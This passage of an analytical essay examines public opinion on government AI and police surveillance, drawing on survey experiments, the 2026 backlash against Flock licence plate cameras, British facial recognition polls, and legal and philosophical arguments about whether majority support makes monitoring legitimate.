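Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to government AI. In this theory, a principal, such as a voter or a minister, delegates a task to an agent who knows more about it, and then has trouble checking what the agent does. The researchers expect three problems when the agent is an AI system. People cannot see how the system reaches its decisions (a lack of "assessability"), the state loses the staff it would need to manage without the system ("dependency"), and citizens cannot effectively challenge a wrong decision (a lack of "contestability"). They call the likely result "failure by success", in which AI works well at first, so governments use more of it, and the problems become obvious only when it is hard to go back.

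To test this, they recruited people in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail, each in one of five randomly assigned versions. In the first version, officials did the work slowly and inconsistently, and in the second, AI did it faster and more consistently. The other three versions also described AI as faster and more consistent, but each added one of the three problems. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and participants had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds.

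After each scenario, participants rated their trust in government and their feeling of losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

| Version of the scenario | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, impossible to assess | 2.66 | 5.43 |

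Reading about the benefits raised trust in the government by half a point but also made people feel less in control. Reading about a problem as well had larger effects. It lowered trust by about a point and raised the feeling of losing control by about 0.9 points, compared with reading only about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

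The effects are large partly because the descriptions were so bleak. In the tax scenario about dependency, the government has dismissed so many auditors that the tax authority is "at the mercy of the AI system". The scenario about challenging decisions ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Anyone who took these descriptions seriously had good reason to trust the government less. None of the versions described human officials who were just as secretive or hard to challenge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from that of bad administration.

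Trust also fell less consistently than the researchers suggest. In the welfare scenario, trust was only 0.20 to 0.24 points lower with dependency or a lack of contestability than with human officials, and these differences could be due to chance. The feeling of losing control rose more consistently, by at least one point for each of the three problems in every scenario, compared with human officials.

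The bail scenario, in which software scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, is the closest to policing. But none of the scenarios involved watching the public, so the experiment is better evidence about government AI in general than about cameras.

### How long the effect of information lasts

Participants in the British experiment gave their opinions immediately after reading, when any effect should be strongest. An American experiment tested whether information still affected opinions days later. In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 MTurk workers to a series of paid surveys and tasks, and 1,502 completed the last survey. In the main task, the workers rated the tone of eight short expert comments. For one group, seven of the eight were favourable to AI, for example that it might judge more consistently than tired or emotional people. Another group read mostly critical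 comments, including one on racial discrimination. A control group read about fashion.

Four to seven days later, the workers received a survey that appeared to come from a different employer. They said how much they supported using algorithms instead of human officials to decide matters such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and who should receive food stamps. Those who had read favourable comments still supported this more than the control group did. The effect was clearest for decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Support for using algorithms in those decisions was 12 percentage points higher after favourable comments and 8 points lower after critical ones.

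Sceptics became more supportive after reading comments about benefits, and supporters became less supportive after reading comments about risks. But the comments had little effect on opinions about parole and restraining orders, where opposition to AI was already strongest. Opinions about the state's power over individuals may therefore be harder to change than opinions about its routine work.

In this experiment, good news had more effect than bad news, whereas in the British one the problems outweighed the benefits. This is probably because the American workers read general predictions, while the British participants read about a particular system that was already failing, which is closer to a real scandal.

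The American researchers also tested whether personal experience with an algorithm changes people's views on government AI. They told some workers that an algorithm had decided whether they would get a better-paid task, and others that a named member of staff had. Workers who believed an algorithm had assigned them were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on government AI did not change, even when they got the worse-paid task. So people may learn more about state AI from reports of what it does to others than from their own encounters with algorithms.

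### American licence plate readers

Licence plate readers became the main real-world test of public support in 2026. The largest controversy was over Flock Safety, an Atlanta company whose cameras record the plate, make, model and colour of passing vehicles. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). *What We Know* (Seets, 2026) puts the number of Flock cameras in the United States at more than 100,000.

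The cameras read license plates instead of faces and, unlike British live facial recognition, keep a record of every car, wanted or not. The case is still relevant to facial recognition because Boudreaux and colleagues found that Americans judged similar uses of the two technologies in much the same way.

#### Before the backlash

Merola, Lum and colleagues (2014) surveyed a random sample of 457 residents for *Community Support for License Plate Recognition*. They found substantial support for many police uses of the technology, although the public apparently did not know much about how it worked.

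Two surveys published shortly before the backlash also looked favourable, but camera companies had paid for them. *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Americans broadly supported plate readers but expected visible signs, clear limits on how long data is kept, and accountability. *Public aid or public worry?* (Yu, 2026), written for the camera maker Hanwha Vision, concludes that Americans back plate readers only under strict oversight.

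If much of the early support was conditional, part of its apparent collapse later in the summer may come from the answers pollsters offered. Someone who wants plate readers with strict rules counts as a supporter if a pollster offers that answer, but may choose "oppose" if the only other choice is to support the cameras as they are.

#### From shared data to cancelled contracts

Function creep is the use of a system or its data for something other than its original purpose, and stored licence plate records make it easy. *EFF's Policy Position on ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid, Schwartz and Tsukayama, 2026) explains that police, private vendors and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, can search the databases after the fact. The EFF, a digital rights group, wants the cameras eliminated. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes another new use from July 2025,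 in which Flock's AI reports patterns of movement to the police as "suspicious".

Immigration enforcement was the main issue at first. As the federal government stepped up deportations, residents urged their cities to stop using license plate cameras for fear that the data would help immigration officers, and some cities did (Michigan Public, *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers*, February 2026). In April, Spokane County in Washington State deactivated nearly 100 cameras.

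Stories about officers misusing the cameras spread in August. The Washington Post reported that police had used them to spy on former partners. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes investigations in three Arizona cities, including one into an officer suspected of using the cameras to track down his wife. By mid-September, police had arrested at least three officers, and a fourth had lost his job after a USA Today investigation, according to TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*. News also broke in late August that police had used cameras in Columbus, Ohio, in a 2025 search for a Texas woman who had had an abortion.

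Some opponents began destroying the cameras. By October, state legislatures were passing or considering restrictions, and *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes governments scrambling to control plate readers they had rushed to install. In the National Policing Institute's *Police Leaders Are Building Their Own License Plate Reader Safeguards* (2026), leaders of 21 agencies say the backlash has changed how they will adopt new tools in general.

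#### The polls of August and September

Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 20,000 people, 46% opposed Flock's cameras in their communities and 38% supported them. A year earlier, a majority had supported them. If the two surveys used the same question, support fell by at least 12 points in a year, far more than sampling error could explain.

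The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports a separate survey of 1,435 adults. The institute asked about police use of plate readers in respondents' own communities and did not limit the question to one company. It is a research organisation that works closely with police, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate hostility.

A third survey, Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), asked 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September about police departments using Flock cameras. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messages. It reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by 23 points and that 17% were unsure, which implies that 53% were opposed and 30% in favour.

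| Survey | What respondents judged | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August | Flock cameras in their communities | 38% | 46% |
| National Policing Institute, published by September | Police use of plate readers in their community | 35% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, September | Police departments' use of Flock cameras | 30% | 53% |

Undecided respondents explain only part of the difference. Among people who took a side, opposition was about 55% in the YouGov survey, 61% in the institute's and 64% in Navigator's. The institute's more general question found more opposition than YouGov's, even though naming Flock might be expected to increase opposition, given the news about the company. The polls all show large opposition, but they differ on its exact size.

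Some people who opposed the cameras still wanted to keep existing programmes. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the institute's respondents would keep them. Supporters and undecided people made up only 46% of the sample, so at least a quarter of opponents must have wanted to keep existing programmes. Some may object to new cameras but think it wasteful to scrap old ones. Others probably want tighter rules.

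Other results suggest that much of the opposition is conditional. In a survey by the market research company CivicScience, 43% of people with an opinion supported cancelling contracts over privacy concerns, but 52% supported requiring a case number for every search. New Jersey residents were split on the cameras, but 66% wanted all plate data deleted after six months and 23% opposed this, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026). The Highland County Press' *Limits on license plate reader use, retention needed for privacy* reports that most registered voters in an October poll wanted to restrict the cameras to serious crimes and emergencies or to limit their use to protect privacy.

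### What turned people against the cameras?

No pollster followed the same Americans through these events, so nobody can say exactly which one changed their minds. But the order of events, the reasons people gave and the earlier experiments make some explanations more likely than others.

#### New purposes

There is strong evidence that people judge each purpose separately. In the institute's survey, 88.3% accepted plate readers for finding missing or abducted children, and 17.7% accepted them for monitoring protests. If a department started with the first purpose and later added the second, most people who supported the first use would not support the new one, even with the same cameras.

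There is weaker evidence that using the cameras for new purposes turned national opinion against the cameras as a whole. In September 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 8,832 American adults whether local governments should share plate data with federal agencies for immigration enforcement. If the answers are listed in YouGov's usual order, 40% supported this, 45% opposed it and 15% were unsure. YouGov also asked about ICE using the data to track undocumented immigrants, which 42% supported and 42% opposed.

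Since a majority supported the cameras in 2025, some people must have accepted them while rejecting the sharing of data with immigration officers. These people evidently still saw the original purpose and the new one as separate, but that could change if they concluded that the police could not use the cameras without sharing the data.

Immigration enforcement seems to have turned some city councils against cameras before it changed majority opinion nationally. A council can end a contract because its own residents object, and residents who fear deportation for themselves or their neighbours have more reason to attend a meeting than people who mildly favour cameras. National polls can therefore fail to show when a system starts to lose political support.

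But immigration alone is unlikely to explain why opposition spread so widely. Navigator found that 55% of Republicans were concerned about Flock cameras, and many Republicans favour stricter immigration enforcement. Reason's *The belated backlash against Flock cameras* (2026) also criticises the cameras on libertarian grounds, as pervasive surveillance. Among Hispanic Americans, 29% put data sharing with agencies such as ICE among their top three worries, fewer than the 38% who chose hackers and other unauthorised users.

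Britain's planned law on facial recognition would cover the police and other public bodies, so the question of new purposes now arises in Britain as well as the US. The British surveys described so far provide almost no evidence on whether people would accept the use of police cameras for immigration enforcement. The closest result is the ICO's finding that 72% were comfortable with police comparing footage with immigration records. But that practice uses immigration data to fight crime, and accepting it does not imply accepting the use of police cameras to find people for deportation.

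#### Misuse by officers

Misuse fits the timing better than immigration does. Reports of officers tracking their partners spread in early August, and YouGov published its results on 28 August. Navigator found that 61% of respondents had heard about Flock cameras, 13 points more than had heard about the following year's cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

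Earlier experiments also suggest that news of misuse could have lowered support. Chinese students became less supportive of social credit after reading about its use against a government critic. Karpa and Rochlitz found that information about how governments could abuse digital tools reduced support in all five countries they studied. Together with the timing, these results are moderately strong evidence that news of misuse helped lower support. But no experiment has tested stories about officers spying on their partners, and by August people were also hearing about immigration and abortion.

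Navigator asked respondents to choose up to three worries from a list of eight. A third chose the collection of information about people not suspected of a crime, a third chose collection without consent, and 32% chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. Fewer respondents, 24% of women and 23% of men, chose the risk that people would use the data to stalk someone.

Misuse could still be the cause. A person can read about an officer following his wife and realise for the first time that the system has also recorded everyone else's journeys. If asked about their main worry a few weeks later, they would reasonably name the record of journeys, even though they learned about it from a story about misuse.

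Visible misuse is also a poor measure of total misuse. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that the company had not created police abuse and was the first to build tools to find it. He had an interest in saying so, but a system that logs every search does leave evidence that a system without logs would not. Good records can therefore lead to more scandals at first. Langley also called for states to make illegal use of the data a crime. That would deter some officers but would not limit lawful searches for immigration enforcement.

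#### Visible errors and wrongful arrests

Errors reduce acceptance, but only weak evidence suggests that they turn majorities against police surveillance. In Kugler's experiment, acceptance was probably 10 to 15 points lower among people who read bad news about accuracy than among those who read good news. Most people who read the bad news stayed comfortable with most uses.

In October 2022, 78% of Kugler's respondents were still comfortable with police using facial recognition to identify a murder suspect, even though wrongful arrests, which are more vivid than error rates, had already made the news. The case of Robert Williams in Detroit received national coverage in 2020, and reports of others followed. Detroit did not ban the technology, but in a 2024 settlement with Williams, its police agreed not to arrest people on the basis of a facial recognition match alone.

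Kugler has no comparable figure from before the arrest, so these cases may have reduced support somewhat. Most people can also blame a wrongful arrest on the officers who failed to check the match and still support the software. In Britain, Liberty's allegations of wrongful arrests and the test results on racial bias have also not visibly affected majority support.

Other government systems have ended after their errors harmed many people at once. In the Netherlands, an algorithm for detecting child benefit fraud led officials to wrongly accuse thousands of families, and the government resigned in 2021. In 2020, Britain abandoned an algorithm that set grades for cancelled exams after widespread criticism. In both cases, many people could see that the state had treated them unfairly, and their relatives and neighbours knew they were honest or hard-working.

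Facial recognition harms fewer people, usually one at a time, and others first see that person as a suspect. But more frequent use could change this. If the number of scans grows faster than the error rate falls, more people will know someone the police stopped by mistake.

#### Loss of control

Wuttke and colleagues provide strong experimental evidence that people feel a loss of control when they read about AI that officials cannot understand, replace or correct. The evidence that this feeling turned Americans against license plate readers is moderate at best. People's main worries, data collection without consent and the tracking of everybody's journeys, are consistent with this explanation because both leave individuals with no say. But Navigator did not ask respondents whether they felt anyone could control the system.

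Some opponents also said they would become more supportive if safeguards were in place. When the institute asked what would most increase people's confidence, 41.8% picked audits by an independent outside body, and 57.5% said they would become more supportive if their own police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen. That 57.5% must include more than a fifth of the opponents, even if it also includes every supporter and every undecided person.

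The institute concludes that people's views change in response to governance but not to messages. It tested the messages by showing people accurate but one-sided arguments, which moved their policy preferences by 4.4 points in one direction and 3.0 points in the other. Those effects are small, but comparing them with the effect of safeguards is unfair, because the institute measured how much the messages changed opinions but asked people to predict how they would react to the safeguards. Respondents had also just chosen the safeguards themselves, and few people would say that getting what they had asked for would make no difference.

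The short message in September may also have had little effect because the news in August had already shifted people's opinions, so the original stories could still have had a large effect. The small effect does suggest that a police force will find it difficult to win people back by advertising the cameras' successes.

In the institute's survey, 11.6% of American respondents said that concerns about plate readers had affected where they drove, or whether they went somewhere, in the past year. People's reports of what they did are usually better evidence than the Home Office's figures on what people expect to do, though respondents may exaggerate small changes to make a point.

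### Has British support fallen?

British support for police facial recognition has not visibly fallen during the rollout, but pollsters have rarely asked the same question twice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey, the usual baseline, found that 70% supported police use in criminal investigations and 49% supported police use with appropriate safeguards. The Home Office found 64% support in 2025, six points below the first figure and 15 above the second. Neither comparison is sound, because the Home Office asked about policing in general and mentioned no safeguards.

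| Date | Place | What respondents judged | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | UK | Police use in criminal investigations | 70% | Not given |
| 2021 | Scotland | Police using technology in public to identify people who may be wanted | 66% | Not given |
| January 2025 | Scotland | The same | 72% | 17% |
| January 2025 | England and Wales | Facial recognition in policing | 64% | 11% |
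| February 2025 | UK | Comfort with police use | 63% | 18% |
| January 2026 | England and Wales | Comfort with searches for people on watchlists | Almost 80% | Not given |
| February 2026 | England and Wales | 40 new camera vans | 64% | 17% |

Only the two Scottish results in the table are directly comparable, and they show a rise of six points. They provide little evidence about reactions to the rollout, however, because Police Scotland had not used live facial recognition when either survey was conducted.

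The closest evidence of a trend in England and Wales comes from comparing the Home Office's survey in January 2025 with the Ipsos poll in February 2026. Support was 64% in both, while opposition was 11% in the first and 17% in the second. Some undecided people may have turned against the technology. But Ipsos asked about a plan to put more live cameras in town centres, which is more contentious than facial recognition in general. That question would probably get less support even if nobody had changed their mind, so the matching 64% is a fairly good sign that support had not collapsed by February 2026.

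London should show the effects first because its police use live facial recognition so often, but its polls are not comparable either. In June 2026, 33% of Londoners supported police use of AI "generally", while in 2019 nearly 60% accepted live facial recognition. This difference does not show that support fell, because "AI" covers everything from chatbots to crime prediction, and people tend to be warier of a vague category than of a particular tool. The June poll found more support for specific uses, but those figures cannot be compared with the 2019 result because they cover different tasks, such as linking crimes.

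Almost all of these polls also took place too early to show how people reacted to the most controversial events. The Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, and the police inspectors published their criticism of retrospective searches in November. Of the British polls described here, only the London one took place after that protest, and none took place after the inspectors' criticism. Repeating the Home Office's 2025 question with the same panel would give the first reliable measure of change in England and Wales.

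British live cameras are harder to misuse in the way Americans read about in August, because the system deletes images that match nobody. An officer cannot look up where a former partner walked last week. Retrospective searches and phone checks carry more risk, since an officer could use either to identify a stranger. Participants in the ICO's focus groups already worried about "bad apples" using the phones. If Britain has a scandal like the American one, it is more likely to begin with an officer's private search than with a camera van.

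## Does majority support make state monitoring legitimate?

Majority support is not enough to make state monitoring legitimate in the normative sense, which means that the state has the right to do it, whatever people believe. Descriptive legitimacy, which Bradford and colleagues studied in London, depends on whether people believe the state has that right. Most white people in the American South once believed that their states had the right to enforce segregation, but their belief did not give the states that right. If majority support were enough, American licence plate readers would have been legitimate in 2025 and illegitimate by August 2026, even in towns where the police used them in the same way throughout.

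In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that showing a state is worth having does not show that it has the right to rule a particular person. A company may offer an excellent service, but it can't bill people who never signed up for it. By the same reasoning, the arrests a camera van produces help show whether the van is worth having, but not whether the police have the right to scan everyone who passes. Simmons thinks that legitimacy depends on each person's consent and that few existing states are legitimate, but many other philosophers think a fair democratic procedure can be enough.

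### Why public support should count

People disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety, but the police can follow only one policy on any given street. Giving everyone an equal say is a fair way to choose that policy, and on this view the majority's decision has authority even when the majority is wrong. But the usual way to give people that say is an election followed by an Act of Parliament. People answering a poll have not debated the question, and nobody is accountable for the result.

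Polls have one advantage over elections, because they can measure opinion on a single issue. A vote for a party reveals almost nothing about the voter's view of camera vans. A poll can therefore show whether elected politicians are following the public on this subject, but it cannot authorise anything in their place. In Britain, where Parliament has never passed a specific law on police facial recognition, ministers have relied on polls for authority that polls cannot provide.

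The police also have a practical reason to care about public opinion, because they depend on victims to report crimes and on witnesses to come forward. If most residents hated the cameras, a force might lose more information from the public than it gained from the software. But this is an argument about descriptive legitimacy, since it also applies to a dictator's police, who need informants too.

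A better argument is that people's judgement deserves respect. Someone who lives with frequent burglaries knows the fear and can weigh it against being scanned on the way to the shops. A campaigner or judge would be condescending to overrule that person just because they think that person undervalues privacy.

How much this argument supports depends on whom the pollster asked. Most people in the Home Office survey accepted live cameras in high-crime areas, but the respondents came from across England and Wales, so many of them were judging a trade-off that other people would live with. Surveying residents of the areas where police plan to put the cameras would better respect those residents' judgement.

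### Can people consent by walking past?

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that government rests on consent, though hardly anyone had expressly given it. He held that people consent tacitly by making use of a country, even by "travelling freely on the highway". One could say the same of pedestrians who walk past a police sign and into view of a camera. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor man who speaks no foreign language is not free to leave his country. To say that he consents by staying, Hume argued, is like saying that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

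Simmons set out more exact conditions in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). People can consent by staying silent, for example when the chair of a meeting asks if anyone objects to a new date. But they must know that their silence will count as consent, and they need reasonable time and an easy way to object. The consequences of objecting must also not be too harmful to them.

Live facial recognition meets these conditions poorly. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the force advertised its deployments on social media, displayed large notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards. The judges still thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know it. Edward Bridges, who brought the case, said he had no warning of what the van was doing until he was close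 to it.

A person who knows about the cameras can object only by taking another route, and fixed cameras make that harder. More than 470,000 people passed the fixed cameras in Croydon during the six-month pilot, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the Metropolitan Police planned to install more in London's West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Someone who works in Soho may have no practical way to avoid them. Covering one's face can also attract police attention. In 2019, officers in Romford, east London, stopped a man who had done so near a live camera, and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour after an argument.

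Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process sensitive data, such as measurements of a face, if the person consents or if the processing is strictly necessary for law enforcement. In the Bridges case, the relevant condition was necessity, not the consent of the people scanned.

The best reply to this objection is that states legitimately do many things without everyone's consent, such as collecting taxes and setting speed limits, so the cameras are not illegitimate merely because individuals have not agreed to them. But their defenders then have to rely on collective authorisation, and the public cannot authorise something it has barely heard of. Only a quarter of people in England and Wales had heard much about police facial recognition by January 2025, so the objection still counts against claims based on polls from that time. It would lose force after a well-publicised debate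 in Parliament.

#### Faces in public

Defenders of the cameras can also argue that people on a street have already made their faces public. But in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every setting has norms about which information may pass to whom, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Her later book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes each flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For instance, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness in confidence would object if the doctor told the patient's employer.

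On a busy street, strangers can see a person's face, but few can identify it and most soon forget it. A live facial recognition camera turns the same face into a set of measurements for the police to compare with a list of suspects. This changes who receives the information, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The Court of Appeal also refused to treat the technology like ordinary photography or CCTV. It noted that the technology was new and automated, used data the law classes as sensitive, and captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.

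Nissenbaum's theory helps explain why Kugler's respondents objected so strongly to identifying people who attend Alcoholics Anonymous. It also makes surveys useful for finding out what the norms of a setting are. But Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified, even if it breaks existing norms, when it serves the setting's values and purposes better than the old one did. A survey can show that a camera breaks people's expectations, but deciding whether the change is an improvement takes a moral argument.

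### Majorities and the rights of minorities

A poll counts everyone equally, regardless of how much they have at stake. Most people who support live cameras will never experience a false match. In February 2024, the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker in London, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Support from 64% of the population does not make up for what happened to him. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin famously argued that the point of a right is to protect a person even when most others would be better off without it.

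Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, gives an influential reply in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He points out that people disagree about what rights there are and how far they extend, so somebody has to settle the disagreement. Judges also settle it by majority vote, but among far fewer people. This is a serious argument for letting Parliament decide how much privacy people have in public. It is a much weaker argument for letting polls decide, because Waldron assumes a working legislature that debates the question and a society that takes minority rights seriously.

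Kugler instead argues that a white majority is not imposing its privacy preferences on minorities who object, because race made no detectable difference to comfort in his American study. If he is right, that answers the complaint about imposed preferences, but not the one about who bears the harm. Two groups can be equally willing to accept a system that mistakes members of one for suspects more often than members of the other. His argument is weaker still in Britain, where Black people are more likely than others to object.

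### Opinion formed under censorship

Governments can also influence the opinions they later cite in their support. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count in its favour if they accept it only because that same power made them. The high acceptance of government facial recognition in China may partly fail Williams's test, because the state controls much of what people there can learn about surveillance.

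Official influence alone doesn't make people's opinions worthless. British people also learn about policing from ministers and police press offices, but critics there can respond publicly, and people can find those responses in the newspapers. Even in China, censorship doesn't make acceptance meaningless. A woman who feels safer walking home under cameras is reporting something real about her life, and a fair government would take it into account. But her answer doesn't show that she would still support the system if she knew how the authorities used it against their critics.

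A democracy can weaken its claim to public support without censoring anyone. While the Home Office was consulting on a new law, it announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise fivefold, to 50. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group that wants a ban on live facial recognition, told the ministry that this undermined the consultation and could mean the new law merely approved what had already been decided. The criticism is reasonable, because people who believe a decision has been made have less reason to object, so ministers should not treat their silence as agreement.

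### When acceptance is resignation

In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), Nora Draper and Joseph Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example with privacy policies that hardly anyone can understand. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), an earlier survey of about 1,500 Americans by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

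That survey was about marketing, but Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable found something similar with state surveillance. For *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017), they held focus groups in Britain after Edward Snowden leaked details of mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. Participants were uneasy about this surveillance but felt they could do little about it. If people like them tick "acceptable" in a survey about cameras, the survey will overstate how many people approve.

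Reluctant acceptance is not always resignation, though. Plenty of people dislike airport security but think it necessary, and that judgement deserves as much respect as enthusiasm. A pollster could tell reluctant supporters from resigned respondents by asking whether they would get rid of the system if they could. Of these two groups, only the resigned would say yes. None of the British surveys described here asked this. Resignation probably distorts answers to their questions about acceptability more than answers to the Home Office's question about support, where a resigned person could choose the neutral option.

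Resignation can also end quickly. Some American residents may have put up with licence plate readers because the cameras seemed permanent, then realised they could get rid of them after the first cities cancelled their contracts. A government that counts resignation as support could unexpectedly lose most of that support when people see an alternative.

### How British courts treat public opinion

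*R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* was the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology, according to Tomlinson (2020). Bridges complained about two deployments in Cardiff, one in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and the other outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. In the first, the police were looking for 919 people. The system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests.

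The Court of Appeal found the use unlawful for three reasons, none of which depended on how popular it was:

- The force had interfered with the right to private life without clear enough rules. Its documents allowed officers to add anyone to a watchlist "where intelligence is required", which could mean anybody of interest to the police, and set no real limits on where the cameras could go.
- Its data protection assessment wrongly assumed that it was respecting the right to private life, so it had not properly assessed the risks to the people scanned.
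- It had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its legal duty to promote equality required.

On the last point, the force relied on an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and seen no bias. Of the 208 false alerts, 98.5% involved people he classed as "white north European". But without knowing who had walked past the cameras, nobody could tell whether that was high or low. The manufacturer would not reveal details of the software's training data, and the judges held that commercial secrecy did not excuse the police from their duty.

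The judges also noted that the equality duty helps to reassure people of every race and sex that a public body has taken their interests into account. This is the closest their reasoning comes to public opinion, and it concerns giving people good reason to trust rather than measuring the trust they already have. The ICO (2020) welcomed the ruling for a similar reason, saying that public confidence in the police required a clear legal framework.

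Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, and held that a negligible effect carries no more weight when many other people experience it too. This reasoning helps the police, who may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. But if tiny intrusions on many people do not add up to a large one, it is hard to see why tiny benefits should. A serious wrong to one person would then not be outweighed by a million people each feeling slightly safer.

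Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, lost their case in April 2026. The Metropolitan Police had by then limited live facial recognition cameras to three situations: hotspots for crime or missing people, security operations such as major events, and places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The High Court found that these rules limited officers' discretion enough, and stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) says this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) says the ruling was set to go to appeal.

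The judges did refer to public opinion once, when they agreed with the police that the public would expect decisions about crime hotspots to draw on officers' specialist experience. The official summary of the judgment mentions no survey supporting this. The claim is probably true, but it shows that judges who leave polls aside may still rely on their own idea of what the public thinks.

### Reasonable expectations in American law

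In the United States, public opinion could affect what the Constitution protects. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to carry out a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court has held that police generally carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy "that society is prepared to recognize as reasonable".

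If the test is what society recognises, surveys seem an obvious way to apply it. Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher pioneered this in 1993 by asking people to rate how intrusive various police methods were. Kugler argues that such data fits the existing doctrine and could help courts with facial recognition. For example, a court could treat his respondents' discomfort with a city identifying the audience at a free show as evidence that the intrusion is serious. Without such evidence, judges, who are not typical of the public, have to guess what people expect.

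The main problem with basing privacy rights on people's expectations is circularity. If the police put facial recognition on every street, people will stop expecting to be anonymous there. A court that relied on those expectations would then find that the cameras did not invade privacy, so the police could end the right by ignoring it for long enough. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam made this point in 1974 with the example of a government that announced on television every half-hour that it was placing everyone under comprehensive electronic surveillance. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that actual expectations would be a poor guide in such a case, and that judges would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

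In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested how easily expectations of privacy shift. They surveyed Americans before and after a 2014 ruling that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Immediately after the ruling, expectations of phone privacy rose slightly, but only among people who had heard of it. A year later the effect had vanished. Expectations therefore seem to follow the law less closely than critics assumed. However, the study examined only one court decision, which increased privacy, so it does not show how expectations would change after ten years of walking past cameras. The high acceptance of facial recognition at airports suggests that habit matters.

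The wording of the survey matters too, because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "feel entitled to". Someone may predict that the police will scan their face and still think the police have no right to do it. Questions about comfort or intrusiveness, like those of Kugler and Slobogin, avoid the "predict" meaning, but people's comfort can also change as they get used to being monitored.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reduces the problem by setting a fixed baseline for privacy expectations. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained Google location data on the 19 users near the scene, and eventually the names of three. The justices held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in records of where their phones have been. They wrote that a new technology should not change what people had reasonably expected to keep from the government.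 They judged which expectations count by principles going back to the Fourth Amendment's origins, such as preventing "a too permeating police surveillance". A government therefore cannot weaken the protection merely by watching people more.

The ruling also bears on resignation. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since most users never turned the feature on. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority refused to use participation rates to measure whether a choice is voluntary, partly because no percentage was an obvious cutoff. Google had also warned some users that their phones might not "work correctly" without the feature. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon the expectations test because he considers it hopelessly indeterminate. The case was not about facial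 recognition, so it remains uncertain whether a live scan of a crowd counts as a search.

### What a survey can contribute

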